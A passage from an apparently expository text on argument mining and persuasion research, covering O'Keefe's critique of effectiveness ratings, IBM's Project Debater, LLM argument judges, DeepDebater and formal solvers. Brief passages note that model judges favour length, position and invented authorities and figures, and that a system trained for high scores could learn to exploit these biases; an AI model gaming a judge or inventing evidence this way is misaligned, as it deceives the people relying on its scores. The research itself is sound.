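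The correlation is 0.41 in one analysis and about zero in another. O'Keefe's explanation is that the earlier research correlated individual people's scores, whereas a designer needs to compare messages. In an invented example, eight residents with similar views each read one of two texts supporting the bottle ban, rate how persuasive it is, and later report their support for the ban. Both scales run from 0 to 10.

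| | Ratings by four readers | Average rating | Same readers' later support | Average support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about litter | 9, 7, 5, 3 | 6 | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 5 |
| Text about tap water | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 5 | 9, 7, 5, 3 | 6 |

Across the eight people, ratings and support correlate at 0.90. But the text about tap water produces more support than the text about litter despite having a lower average rating, so a campaigner who relied on the ratings would choose the less effective text.

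O'Keefe suggested that ratings may reflect the rater more than the message. Smokers who already plan to quit tend to find anti-smoking advertisements persuasive, and they are also more likely to quit, so ratings would correlate positively with quitting even if the advertisements had no effect. The same could happen with arguments if people give higher ratings to those whose conclusions they were already close to accepting. IBM asked its raters to disregard their own opinions but didn't test whether they managed to.

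O'Keefe's result doesn't prove that raters can't spot persuasive messages. If the pairs are independent, 58% of 151 is compatible with a true success rate of about 50% to 66%. Experiments also sometimes misidentify the better message, especially when the difference is small, as it usually is. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side, and found small average effects. If an experiment identified the better message only 60% of the time, a perfect judge would appear to be right only 60% of the time. But a perfect judge should still produce a positive average correlation, which O'Keefe didn't find.

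Some researchers think later trials have answered the criticism. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, a study of targeted advertising that relied on people's ratings, cites a trial by Ma and colleagues in which 1,514 American teenagers watched either real anti-vaping advertisements or neutral videos about vaping, once a week for three weeks. The teenagers rated the advertisements as more effective than the neutral videos. A week after the last viewing, those who had seen the advertisements were also less open to vaping, scoring 2.18 on a four-point scale compared with 2.36 for those who had seen the neutral videos.

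This shows that ratings can distinguish a persuasive message from one that wasn't trying to persuade. A campaign designer has the harder task of choosing between messages that are all trying to persuade. The trial included one such comparison, between teenagers who saw advertisements about health and teenagers who saw advertisements about addiction. The health advertisements got higher ratings for how much they discouraged vaping (3.99 against 3.80 out of 5), but the two groups didn't differ significantly in their later openness to vaping (2.16 against 2.21). Ma and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't test ratings of individual messages.

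The trial also suggests that some questions work better than others. Answers to questions like "How much does this ad discourage you from vaping?" predicted later openness to vaping much better than ratings of whether an advertisement was convincing, informative or attention-grabbing. *Interpreting Perceived Effectiveness* tested messages recommending colorectal cancer screening on 195 people. Ratings were too low when they came from people under 50, who weren't the intended audience, and too high when the question was about the effect on a more abstract group. Argument researchers may have introduced similar errors by asking experts to imagine an audience and crowd workers to guess what "most people" would prefer.

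Measuring persuasion directly is more expensive than collecting ratings, but it doesn't require tracking people's behaviour. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) examined 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Researchers can therefore show different messages to different groups and compare the groups' stated views afterwards. American political campaigns already do this on a large scale. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 such experiments from 2018 and 2020, which tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Some advertisements were more persuasive than others, by small but meaningful amounts, and common theories of persuasive advertising predicted these differences only to a limited extent.

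## Project Debater and what its audiences voted for (2011 to 2021)

IBM's researchers mined claims and collected quality ratings partly because they were building Project Debater, a computer system meant to debate a human expert on stage. Audiences voted on the motion before and after each debate, and also said which side had taught them more. In the system's best-known debate, one side gained more votes, but the audience said it had learned more from the other.

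Noam Slonim, a researcher at IBM's laboratory in Haifa, Israel, thought of the project in 2011, soon after IBM's Watson computer had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, according to Carville and Kahn's *IBM’s AI ‘Miss Debater’ Was Strong on Facts, Short on Emotion* (2019). Work began in 2012, and Slonim went on to lead it with Ranit Aharonov. Like Watson, and the chess computer Deep Blue before it, Debater was a public "grand challenge". Aharonov wanted a distant target that would force the team to develop ways of finding relevant information in a mass of text and presenting it so that people could make better decisions. Beating human debaters didn't interest Aharonov as a goal in itself, according to iTnews' *IBM's Project Debater loses live debate to human champion* (2019). A contest is an odd test of whether a system helps people decide, because the speech that wins the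 most votes needn't be the most helpful one.

### One motion through four modules

In *An autonomous debating system*, published in *Nature*, Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) describe how Debater worked. They thought it implausible that a single neural network could hold a debate, so they divided the job among four modules. In February 2019, the system received the motion "We should subsidize preschool" 15 minutes before a debate.

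The first module mined arguments from about 400 million newspaper articles. Long before the debate, it had split them into sentences and indexed these by their words and by the people, organisations and Wikipedia topics they mentioned. Given the motion, it searched this index for claims and evidence about preschool. Neural networks ranked the sentences by how likely they were to be relevant arguments, and other components worked out which side each one supported. This is presumably how Debater found a study by an Australian institute linking preschool to better test scores. Debater also quoted Gough Whitlam, a former Australian prime minister, and dated the words to 1973, although iTnews traced them to a 1972 speech. The steps Slonim and colleagues describe test whether a sentence is relevant and on the right side, but not whether it is accurate.

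The second module was a knowledge base of arguments that recur across many debates. For example, opponents of almost any ban can warn of a black market. But nobody expects a black market in internet cookies, as Slonim pointed out in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, so the system used a classifier to decide which groups of arguments suited a motion. People had written the arguments or edited ones that a program extracted. In the preschool debate, Debater said that giving opportunities to the less fortunate was a moral obligation, and asked whether its opponents would "prefer poor people on their doorsteps". Neither line mentions preschool, so both probably came from the knowledge base.

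A third module handled rebuttal. While preparing, it listed claims the opponent might make, taking them from the mined arguments, the knowledge base and, for some topics, a website of model debates. Watson's speech recognition then transcribed the opponent's speech, and the module checked the text for the listed claims. For each match, it offered a prepared counterargument or a piece of mined evidence. Certain words, such as "harmful", could also trigger a ready-made reply. An opponent who made a claim that wasn't on the list might get no answer.

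The last module built the speech. It removed repetitive arguments, grouped the rest by meaning and gave each group a theme, such as "poverty". It then picked a varied set of high-quality arguments and arranged them using a template. IBM researchers had earlier trained a network to choose the more convincing of two pieces of evidence, and Slonim and colleagues relied on that work to judge quality. So a "high-quality" argument in Debater was close to one that would win a vote on which was more convincing.

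### Two debates in 2018

Debater first appeared in public in June 2018, at IBM's offices in San Francisco. Each side gave a four-minute opening speech, a four-minute rebuttal and a two-minute summary. In the first debate, Debater faced Noa Ovadia, a former Israeli national champion, and argued that governments should subsidise space exploration. Ovadia replied that governments had better uses for the money. Debater answered that nobody was calling space the only item on the budget, and that the benefits to society justified the spending. In the second debate, it faced Dan Zafrir, another Israeli debater, and argued for more telemedicine.

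Reports of the results conflict. The Irish Times scored it as one win each, while Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* reported one win for Debater and one near tie. According to KQED, IBM didn't try to declare a winner. Scientific American's introduction to its interview with Slonim said that nine people changed their stance in the telemedicine debate. The result was clearer on the other question, which debater had enriched the audience's knowledge more, at least in the space debate. IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate* reports that most of the audience thought Debater had done so more than Ovadia.

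### The preschool debate

Debater's opponent in February 2019 was Harish Natarajan, who had won the European debating championship in 2012 and reached the world final in 2016. About 800 people watched in San Francisco. Debater cited research that preschool helps children do better at school and makes them less likely to commit crimes later. Natarajan called preschool subsidies a politically motivated giveaway to middle-class families, many of whom already sent their children to preschool, and argued that other programmes would do more for the poor.

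Felix's *Should we subsidise pre-schools?* (2019) gives the votes. The final figure for undecided voters is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| For subsidies (Debater's side) | 79% | 62% | −17 |
| Against subsidies (Natarajan's side) | 13% | 30% | +17 |
| Undecided | 8% | 8% | 0 |

Natarajan won because he gained more votes. But 58% of the audience said Debater had better enriched their knowledge of the topic, while 20% said the same of Natarajan.

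These answers are compatible because most of the audience already supported subsidies. A supporter who hears about three new studies in favour of preschool learns something, but was already on Debater's side. Natarajan didn't need new facts because his case was largely what Pollock calls an undercutting defeater. If the money would mostly go to families who already pay for preschool, evidence that preschool is good for children is not much of a reason to subsidise it. Listeners could accept every study Debater cited, say that Debater taught them more, and still vote against subsidies.

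The voting rule also favoured Natarajan. Slonim and colleagues point out that he could win over up to 87% of the audience, compared with 21% for Debater. If each debater had persuaded about 26% of the people who started on the opposite side, and the undecided had stayed undecided, Natarajan would have gained 20 points from Debater's supporters and lost 3 of his own, which matches the published net gain of 17. The totals are therefore compatible with two equally persuasive debaters, but they don't include how many people moved in each direction, so they can't confirm that this is what happened.

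Delivery probably mattered too. Slonim described it to Carville and Kahn as "human territory", and said elsewhere that the team had focused more on logic and evidence than on emotion. TechTarget's *IBM's Project Debater loses debate but shows off AI prowess* (2019) attributed Natarajan's win to his smoother rhetoric and to his argument about limited government budgets, which Debater largely failed to answer. That was a reporter's judgment, and nobody surveyed the audience about its reasons.

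Neither figure is a very good measurement. The vote comes closer to measuring persuasion than a rating does, but it had no control group, and some people might have changed their answers just from thinking about preschool for half an hour. The other question recorded whether people felt better informed, but nobody tested what they had learned, and a speech full of numbers and named institutes may seem informative even if listeners remember none of it. Slonim also thought that audiences found Debater's data reliable because it came from a machine. If so, its lead on this question may partly reflect trust in computers. Slonim said that Debater had scored significantly higher than people on the same question in almost all its debates with them.

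### Scoring speeches on 78 motions

One debate is weak evidence of how well a system works in general, so Slonim and colleagues also tested Debater on 78 motions. For each motion, they collected up to nine opening speeches: one from Debater, two from expert human debaters and up to six from other sources. One of the six came from a program that summarises documents, and another from a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that the researchers had adapted to write speeches. The other four were strings of separate arguments. GPT-2 generated one set, an argument search engine found another, people wrote a third for only 23 motions, and Debater's own mining module supplied the fourth, from which people had removed the mistakes.

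Fifteen crowd workers read each speech without knowing its source. They imagined themselves in a debate audience and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that "This speech is a good opening speech for supporting the topic". Debater scored significantly higher than all six alternatives. Its scores were fairly close to those of the human experts, but still significantly lower.

In a second test, 20 workers per motion read an opening speech by Debater, a human expert's speech for the other side, and a second speech by Debater meant to include a rebuttal. They rated whether the first speaker was giving "a decent performance". Debater averaged above the neutral score of 3 on 75 of the 78 motions, and at least 4 on 50 of them.

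The second test was easier than a real debate. The human expert had been replying to another person's opening speech, so Debater never faced an opponent who had heard its arguments and was looking for the weak ones. The workers also read the speeches rather than hearing them, which removed Debater's disadvantage in delivery. "Decent" is also a low standard. Slonim and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation was partial and that they had no full performance by an experienced debater to compare with Debater's.

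Neither test measured whether anyone changed their mind. The first collected something close to ratings of effectiveness, and O'Keefe's review found that such ratings poorly predict which of two messages is more persuasive. Debater was rated nearly as highly as the experts, but that doesn't show that it would have persuaded nearly as many people.

An analysis of 36 further motions showed where the system failed. Its three speeches averaged 1,496 words on the motions where it scored best and 793 where it scored worst, mainly because it had found fewer usable arguments in the newspapers. Some mistakes spoiled whole speeches. When asked to support more use of artificial insemination, Debater included arguments about livestock. On a motion against subsidising athletes, it made several points about how sport damages athletes' health but only partly addressed whether subsidies were a good policy.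 Staying on a motion's topic is easier than addressing its specific question, a distinction that was also central to the preschool debate.

### Why a debate has no clear winner

Slonim and colleagues argue that chess, Go and *Jeopardy!* lie within AI's "comfort zone" and that debate lies outside it. A game's rules define the winner, so a program can play many times and learn from the results. It can often calculate how good a move is, and it may win with moves that no human understands. A debate has no agreed measure of who won. An audience vote depends on what people believed beforehand and on personal opinions that researchers can't easily control for. Even if a computer could name the winner instantly, there would be far too many possible speeches for it to search them the way a chess program searches moves.

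They also thought it implausible that a machine could win a debate with a strategy its audience couldn't follow. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because listeners can understand a speaker's words without noticing what the speaker has left out. In the bottle dispute, a speaker could leave out the exemption for emergencies, a strategy that works only if the audience doesn't notice it.

The article concluded that humans were still better than AI at debate. That was true in 2021, but by 2026 AI had beaten skilled human debaters.

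### Scripts, missed points and too few debates

Chris Reed, an argumentation researcher at the University of Dundee, attended the 2018 event, which Debater opened with "Hello Noa. We meet again". In *IBM's debating computer*, Reed (2018) doubted that obviously scripted lines helped to show off the technology, though he found the rest an impressive feat of engineering. According to Fortune (2018), IBM said that nobody had arranged Debater's arguments in advance, apart from a brief introduction. IBM had picked the topics from a list of about 100 that it expected to work well, according to the BBC's *IBM’s machine argues, pretty convincingly, with humans*, but said it had never trained Debater on them.

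The *Nature* article gives a more exact answer by dividing up the words in Debater's speeches on the 78 motions.

| Source of the words | Share |
|---|---|
| Mined arguments | 41.8% |
| Knowledge base | 27.0% |
| Canned text | 17.6% |
| Rebuttals | 11.3% |
| Opponent's claims, introduced for rebuttal | 2.4% |

Slonim and colleagues emphasise that less than 18% of the system's words were canned. But people had also written or edited the texts in the knowledge base, which brings the share of prepared words to about 45%, before counting any prepared rebuttals. The system chose which of these texts to use, and choosing well was difficult, as the livestock arguments show. Still, when audience members admired a well-phrased moral appeal, a person had often written it.

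At a later event, a listener asked how the system made its jokes. Slonim explained that these also came from a bank of prepared remarks, and that the system sometimes used one at the wrong moment. He defended the practice by saying that humour is one of the tools debaters use. Mitchell (2021), in *Debating with Robots*, took the exchange as a reminder that some of the most impressive displays of machine intelligence may really be human inventions.

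Critics also found that Debater didn't engage enough with its opponents, as with Natarajan's point about budgets. But Ovadia told KQED that the system could identify the main point of her arguments and respond to it, though it made too many blanket statements. Reed was impressed that it answered some objections before anyone had raised them. The criticism and the praise both fit a design that depended on predicting objections, since it would do well whenever the prediction was right. Before the preschool debate, IBM's research director, Dario Gil, warned the audience that Debater might repeat itself or make mistakes.

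The *Nature* article covers only three live debates, which is too few to establish how persuasive the system was. Slonim and colleagues reply that it is hard to organise even one debate before a large, impartial audience. Roush, Gonier and colleagues later described the debate format as simpler and shorter than the one their own system was built for (*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, 2025).

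### From winning debates to summarising opinions

In November 2019, IBM took Debater to the Cambridge Union, a student debating society, to debate whether AI would do more harm than good. This time Debater gave the opening speech for both sides, and two people on each side continued the case. It drew on about 1,100 short arguments that members of the public had submitted online. The system classified 570 as supporting the motion and 511 as opposing it, and discarded the rest. The side defending AI won with 51% of the vote.

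This arrangement suited Aharonov's original aim better, because a system that speaks for both sides can't favour either. But Mitchell counted five points in each speech and judged them superficially developed, possibly because the website limited each submission to a few hundred characters. The passage on unemployment made the same point several times in slightly different words.

IBM then refined the software into "key point analysis", which condenses thousands of comments into a few main points, and used it in 2020 on the television series *That's Debatable*. A model trained on about 30,000 rated arguments scored the comments for quality. Slonim told Fortune (2020) that these ratings had taught the system what a coherent, strong argument was. But judging by the numbers, these were probably the ratings Gretz and colleagues collected, in which raters said whether they would recommend each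 argument for a friend's speech. In that case, a summary for policymakers could favour the arguments best suited to a speech.

*Advances in Debating Technologies* (2021) explains that the team made many of Debater's components free for academic research. IBM also planned to sell the technology to its cloud customers. By 2021 Slonim was working on software for open-ended conversation, where he expected Debater's approach to backfire because someone who hears one piece of evidence after another against their view will probably become defensive. From 2022 he led IBM's work on practical uses of large language models, which could write a whole debate speech without separate modules. He moved to Google in September 2025.

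## Language models as miners, raters and debaters (2022 to 2026)

Project Debater needed a separately trained component for almost every step, from finding claims to ranking evidence. A large language model can attempt any of these steps when given a written prompt. In 2016, a researcher building a program to tell whether one sentence supports or attacks another had to collect labelled examples and train a classifier on them. Today the researcher can give a language model the two sentences, describe the labels and ask which one applies, which is called zero-shot prompting. Few-shot prompting adds a few solved examples, and chain-of-thought prompting adds an instruction to reason step by step before answering.

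In *Large Language Models in Argument Mining*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 250 papers and concluded that prompting had fundamentally changed the field. One model can now find claims, identify which side they support and summarise them, so the boundaries between tasks matter less.

Models have also started to supply the labels. For one dataset, GPT-4 proposed pieces of evidence and judged whether they were sufficient, and people then confirmed or corrected its proposals, which saved time. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it found more of the evidence but made twice as many subtle fabrications. People who review a model's proposals also tend to leave its quirks of style in place. If a model from the same family later scores systems trained on those labels, the evaluation becomes circular.

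Other problems have changed little. Programs do well on claims that a writer states outright, but often miss claims that a metaphor or story only implies. Datasets still define their terms differently, so a premise is a full clause in one and the shortest possible stretch of text in another. Although prompting removes the need for training data, researchers still need human labels to check the answers.

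### Scores on 46 tasks

Ajjour and colleagues tested ten open models from five families, along with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on the 46 tasks in ArgBench. The table gives average F1 scores for GPT-4.1 and the best open model, Llama-3.3-70B, when each prompt included four examples.

| Type of task | Example | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Does this sentence support or attack that one? | 0.60 | 0.53 |
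| Perspective | Is this claim for or against the motion? | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reasoning | Which fallacy does this argument commit? | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Quality | Which of these two arguments is better? | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Judging quality is even harder than the table suggests. Five of the nine quality tasks have two possible answers, three have three possible answers and one has six, so random guessing would score about 0.41 if every answer were equally common. On the reasoning tasks, guessing would score about 0.25. GPT-4.1 is therefore far above guessing when it identifies fallacies, but only slightly above it when it judges quality. Some open models scored below 0.41, including Mistral-22B, which tended to answer "better" whichever argument it saw.

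Using bigger models helped least when the task was rating argument quality, and training models for that task added little. When models rated the debate-site texts from the 2017 taxonomy study as low, medium or high quality, the best trained model scored 0.56, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4.1 without task-specific training. The experts whose ratings the models were scored against had often disagreed with each other, which may limit how well any model can do.

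Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4.1's score on the reasoning tasks from 0.56 to 0.47. Ajjour and colleagues found that models had trouble with emotional language and often failed to follow the instructions. Qwen3-32B, for instance, left its reasoning unfinished in 78% of cases. Some low scores may therefore be due more to badly formatted answers than to misunderstood arguments.

For argument-writing tasks, the benchmark measures how similar the model's text is in meaning to a reference text. GPT-4.1 scored 0.87, which can't be compared with the F1 scores. Similarity is also a poor guide to quality, partly because a good counterargument may make a point that the reference text doesn't contain. When three people rated counterarguments by four of the open models, Mistral-22B averaged 3.5 out of 5 for argumentativeness and Phi-3.5 averaged 2.3, although their similarity scores were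 close, at 0.83 and 0.79.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced it. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified arguments from three debate sites with 86% to 96% accuracy, depending on the site and the wording of the prompt. But classification was already one of the easier tasks, so this result doesn't show that newer models have become good at judging argument quality.

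### Learning the dataset instead of the argument

BERT's near-human score on the warrant task came from clues in the wording, and other mining results may have a similar explanation. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, tested this on 17 datasets that label sentences as arguments or non-arguments. They trained four BERT-type models on each dataset and tested them on all 17. The best scores on the datasets the models had trained on averaged 0.79. Of the scores on other datasets, 97% were below that average, 62% below 0.65, and 8% below 0.5, roughly what guessing would achieve.

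The researchers then removed punctuation and the words that link the parts of an argument, such as "because" and "against", which left about half of each sentence. "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". BERT's average score across all these tests fell only from 0.58 to 0.56, but that isn't strong evidence, because a score so close to guessing can't fall much further. Scores on familiar datasets had more room to fall, yet the best score on Stab and Gurevych's essays dropped only from 0.78 to 0.73, and on a set of medical abstracts only from 0.89 to 0.87. The models had presumably learned which subjects and content words went with the label "argument" in each dataset.

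Part of the failure to transfer is less worrying, because it comes from the datasets defining arguments differently. One dataset relies on just five markers, including "so", "if" and "but". A model scored 0.96 on it, but there is no reason to expect what the model learned to work on other datasets.

Feger and colleagues didn't test large language models, but Ajjour and colleagues ran a related experiment on eight of them. They tested each model on a task after training it either on that task or on the other 45. Averaged over five such tasks, every model did worse after training on the other 45, which suggests that much of what larger models learn in training is also specific to a task. A model that is only prompted can't pick up shortcuts this way, but it may have seen the test data when its developer first trained it, and most developers don't disclose their training data.

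### Telling a model what quality means

In *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (2024), Henning Wachsmuth and seven co-authors proposed a way to improve quality ratings. They identified two main obstacles, which are that researchers use many different notions of quality and that people perceive quality differently. They give the example of arguing against censoring a racial slur in *Huckleberry Finn* by claiming that Mark Twain captured everyday Midwestern English in the book. The claim is relevant, but its effectiveness depends on the reader.

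They argued that a language model has probably been trained on enough text to judge an argument in almost any context, but needs to be told what matters in a particular one. Fine-tuning it on existing ratings would only teach it the priorities of the people who made them. They therefore proposed training models systematically on instructions that explain theories of argument, the setting and audience, ethical constraints, and ways of solving problems that involve arguments. A model trained this way could rate the bottle text for cogency when advising a council committee, and for effectiveness when helping a campaigner win votes.

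This would at least make researchers say which kind of quality they want. But they would still have to check whether a model given the definition of cogency is really rating cogency. For that they need human ratings that separate cogency from effectiveness, which are hard to get, as the 2017 scores showed.

Early tests of models as raters gave mixed results. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) found moderately high agreement between models and human experts on most dimensions of the taxonomy. Adding models to a group of annotators also significantly improved the group's agreement, though this does not necessarily make the labels more accurate.

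### Twelve models and one crowd worker per pair

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, ran a larger test of 12 open models, using 1,271 arguments on 20 topics from a debate portal. Crowd workers had compared 13,952 pairs of these arguments, choosing the one with better logical, rhetorical or dialectical quality or calling a tie. Each model answered the same questions three times, and the researchers took its most common answer. They used the Bradley–Terry model to turn these answers into a ranking of the arguments, and compared it with the ranking based on the workers' choices.

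The best model was Llama-70B with three examples in the prompt. The table compares its average result across the three kinds of quality with those of two simple rules and a weaker model.

| | Same answer as the worker | Reported kappa | Rank correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.8% | 0.29 | −0.01 |
| Always giving the most common answer | 46.9% | 0.43 | 0.12 |
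| Mistral-22B, no examples | 42.9% | 0.38 | −0.09 |
| Llama-70B, three examples | 52.9% | 0.49 | 0.48 |

These kappas aren't comparable with those from other studies, because random guessing gets 0.29 here when it should get 0. The best kappa, 0.493, therefore can't be read as moderate agreement, as it normally would be. If chance agreement is about 36%, as the first row suggests, the usual formula gives Llama-70B a kappa of about 0.27. The model matched the workers only six percentage points more often than a rule that always gives the same answer.

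The rankings are better evidence that Llama-70B was responding to the arguments. Its correlation with the human ranking was between 0.327 and 0.477, depending on the measure, while the simple rules had little or no correlation. Checking the rankings is useful because Mistral-22B matched the workers on 43% of pairs just by choosing the second argument too often, but its ranking had no useful relation to theirs.

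Llama-70B did almost equally well on all three kinds of quality, with rank correlations of 0.48 for logic, 0.49 for rhetoric and 0.46 for dialectic. It may have rated each kind separately, or its ratings may all reflect one overall assessment of each argument, as human ratings seem to. The prompts didn't include an instruction to ignore the other two kinds.

One set of prompts did explain the parts of each kind of quality, such as whether the premises are relevant and sufficient. These explanations raised Llama-70B's rank correlation only from 0.44 to 0.47 and lowered the second-best model's, Qwen2.5-72B, from 0.47 to 0.44. This is mildly discouraging for the 2024 proposal, although it called for training models on such instructions, not just adding them to a prompt.

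### When the answer key is one person's opinion

Only one crowd worker judged each pair. When a model disagrees with that worker, the model may be wrong, the worker may be wrong, or the two arguments may be about equally good.

Suppose that each pair has an answer most careful readers would eventually settle on, that ties are impossible, and that a worker gives the settled answer 75% of the time. A perfect judge would then match the workers on only 75% of pairs. A judge who is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the workers', would match them on 65% of pairs, made up of the 60% where both are right (0.80 × 0.75) and the 5% where both are wrong (0.20 × 0.25). A judge who is right only 65% of the time would get the same score if the workers never made mistakes. Researchers can't tell these two judges apart by their scores unless they know how reliable the workers are.

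Researchers could estimate the ceiling that noisy labels put on a model's score by asking several people about each pair. This collection relied instead on hiring workers whose earlier jobs had a 95% approval rate, so the true ceiling is unknown. It is probably higher for the rankings than for single pairs, because each argument appeared in about 22 comparisons and some of the workers' mistakes would cancel out. Noisy labels are therefore a more plausible explanation for the 52.9% than for the moderate correlations.

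### Judges that agree with each other

Most of the models Ocampo and colleagues tested gave the same answer nearly every time a pair was repeated. The best models also produced similar rankings. Qwen2.5-72B's ranking correlated at 0.82 with Llama-70B's, while neither exceeded 0.48 with the human ranking. The gap is partly due to noise in the workers' answers, which would lower every model's correlation with the human ranking but not the correlation between models. The models may also share preferences that people don't have. Ocampo and colleagues suggest combining several models, which would help only if their mistakes differ.

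Two papers from August 2026 suggest that language models share preferences. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) used frontier models to judge debates against the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, which are rules for cooperative conversation. The judges often agreed strongly, partly because some came from the same model family, but their consensus didn't reliably match the official labels. It matched them least well on the maxim closest to whether a claim deserves belief, the maxim of quality, which tells speakers not to say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for.

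*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared model judges with three human raters in scoring legal reasoning about human rights cases. The model judges were consistent, but their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.16 to 0.33. The correlations were bound to be fairly low because the human raters gave nearly everything a 4 or 5 out of 5, which left little variation to predict.

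Newer models seem to be better judges. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) scores models by their average loss, a measure of error, so lower is better. GPT-5 did best at 0.211, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.222. GPT-4.1, the strongest model in ArgBench, scored 0.338, and GPT-4o scored 0.365. GPT-5's loss was more than a third lower than GPT-4.1's, so ArgBench probably understates what models could do by late 2025.

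### Length, order and tone

Like human voters, model judges have a well-documented preference for longer texts. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that model judges preferred longer arguments even when these were worse and less persuasive. At first, the researchers couldn't tell whether a new prompt had improved the arguments or just lengthened them.

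Length can also cause mistakes. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) compared models' rankings of the arguments in a debate with a ranking from a gradual semantics, which calculates each argument's strength from attacks and supports. With a simple prompt, the models did best on short arguments and struggled with long ones. Solved examples or step-by-step reasoning reduced the problem.

The order of the arguments also matters. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-4 favoured whichever side came second, and that the names used for the two sides influenced its verdicts. Researchers can check for order bias by asking about each pair twice, with the arguments swapped the second time. If the judge picks the argument in the same position both times, its verdicts conflict and the pair should count as a tie.

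Swapping the order doesn't help with biases about tone and detail. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), model judges favour answers that cite authorities, give numbers or use technical terms, and overlook whether those details are correct. In the bottle dispute, a campaigner could exploit this by adding an invented laboratory and contamination figure to the false claim about a failed safety test. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4 also penalised rhetorical questions more than people did when judging whether a passage answered a question.

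Much of this evidence comes from models current in 2023 and 2024, and newer judges may be less biased. But anyone who uses a model to score arguments still needs to test for these preferences, because a system trained to get high scores could learn to exploit them.

### DeepDebater and its judges

In November 2025, Roush and colleagues presented DeepDebater, a system for American policy debate. In this school and college contest, one team proposes a plan and the other argues against it. Speakers rely on "cards", which are quotations from published sources, each with a citation and a one-line summary.

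The system consists of teams of agents, which are copies of GPT-4.1 mini with different roles. One agent writes search terms and looks through more than 3 million cards from real tournaments. Others choose the evidence and write the argument in a fixed format, and a reviewer criticises the draft. The team repeats this until the reviewer is satisfied or it reaches a limit. For a motion on plastic bottles, the debate would go like this:

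1. The affirmative agents write a plan, such as a ban on sales from a certain date.
2. Separate teams find cards showing that bottles do harm, that nobody is fixing the problem and that the plan would work. Other teams build "advantages", which are chains of evidence that lead from the plan to some large benefit.
3. The negative agents read the whole case and prepare several replies. They might argue that the plan doesn't fit the motion, that it would harm the economy, that a deposit scheme would be better, or that the case rests on bad philosophy. They also attack individual cards.
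4. Agents write the remaining speeches and simulate cross-examinations, with the full transcript so far as context.
5. A judge agent reads the transcript, picks a winner and explains the decision.

Other software then reads the speeches aloud through animated portraits. A person can also take over any speech.

Project Debater's knowledge base let it make moral appeals without evidence, whereas DeepDebater must trace every substantive claim to a card. This requirement makes invented evidence less likely, but a genuine quotation can still come from a bad source, and the card's summary may exaggerate it.

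People judged only a small part of the system's work. Five experienced debate coaches rated three advantages by DeepDebater and three by human debaters, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 1 to 5, DeepDebater's averaged 4.32 for quality and the human ones 3.65. DeepDebater also scored higher for factual accuracy (4.45 against 3.98) and for how faithfully the summaries matched the quotations (4.81 against 4.05). Six texts are too few to show that DeepDebater generally writes better advantages than people do.

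Language models judged the complete debates. In 20 simulated rounds, DeepDebater faced opening cases that people had written, but no live opponent. A Gemini model gave it 17 wins. Roush and colleagues then had Claude and GPT-4.1 judge the same transcripts. Claude gave DeepDebater 80% of the rounds, and GPT-4.1, which is closely related to the model behind the debating agents, reportedly gave it 83%. The 83% must contain an error or an unexplained adjustment, since 16 wins out of 20 is 80% and 17 is 85%.

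Agreement among the three judges doesn't show that they were right, because they may share biases. Gemini often praised the quality and density of DeepDebater's evidence, and model judges tend to overvalue dense citation. Dense citation is also a strength in policy debate, so the praise may have been deserved. A panel of human judges could have settled this by reading the same 20 transcripts.

Roush and colleagues call the system "superpersuasive", but they didn't measure whether it changed anyone's mind. Policy debate judges are supposed to decide who argued better under the rules, whatever they believe about the plan.

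### From text to a formal solver

Other researchers use a language model only to extract the arguments, then use a formal method to decide which ones to accept. *ARGUS* (Caputo, Greco and La Cava, 2026) describes a tool that takes raw text and produces Dung's extensions. A language model carries out the same steps as Stab and Gurevych's essay program, and the tool passes the resulting graph to Aspartix, a program that computes the grounded, preferred or stable extensions.

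The solver applies its rules exactly, so an argument's length or confident tone doesn't affect the result. But it can't detect a misplaced link, such as the one that made the bottle ban lose under Stab and Gurevych's method. ARGUS therefore lets a person correct the output of each step, for example by adding an argument the model missed. Caputo and colleagues don't report how accurate the graphs are or how many corrections each one needs.

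ARGUS also records only attacks and supports between pieces of text, so it cannot directly show an objection to the step from a premise to a conclusion.

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) uses a similar combination in a web application that answers yes-or-no questions. It displays the arguments behind each answer so that users can find mistakes and contest them, and it can draw information from trusted outside sources. Someone who asked whether the town should ban bottles could reject the claim about the failed safety test without rejecting the whole answer, although this depends on the user knowing that the claim is false.

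### Asking critical questions

A language model can also help a reader test an argument by writing critical questions like Walton's. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) cites earlier work showing that questions based on Walton's theory and questions written by language models tend to target different aspects of an argument, so using both covers more of the argument's weak points.

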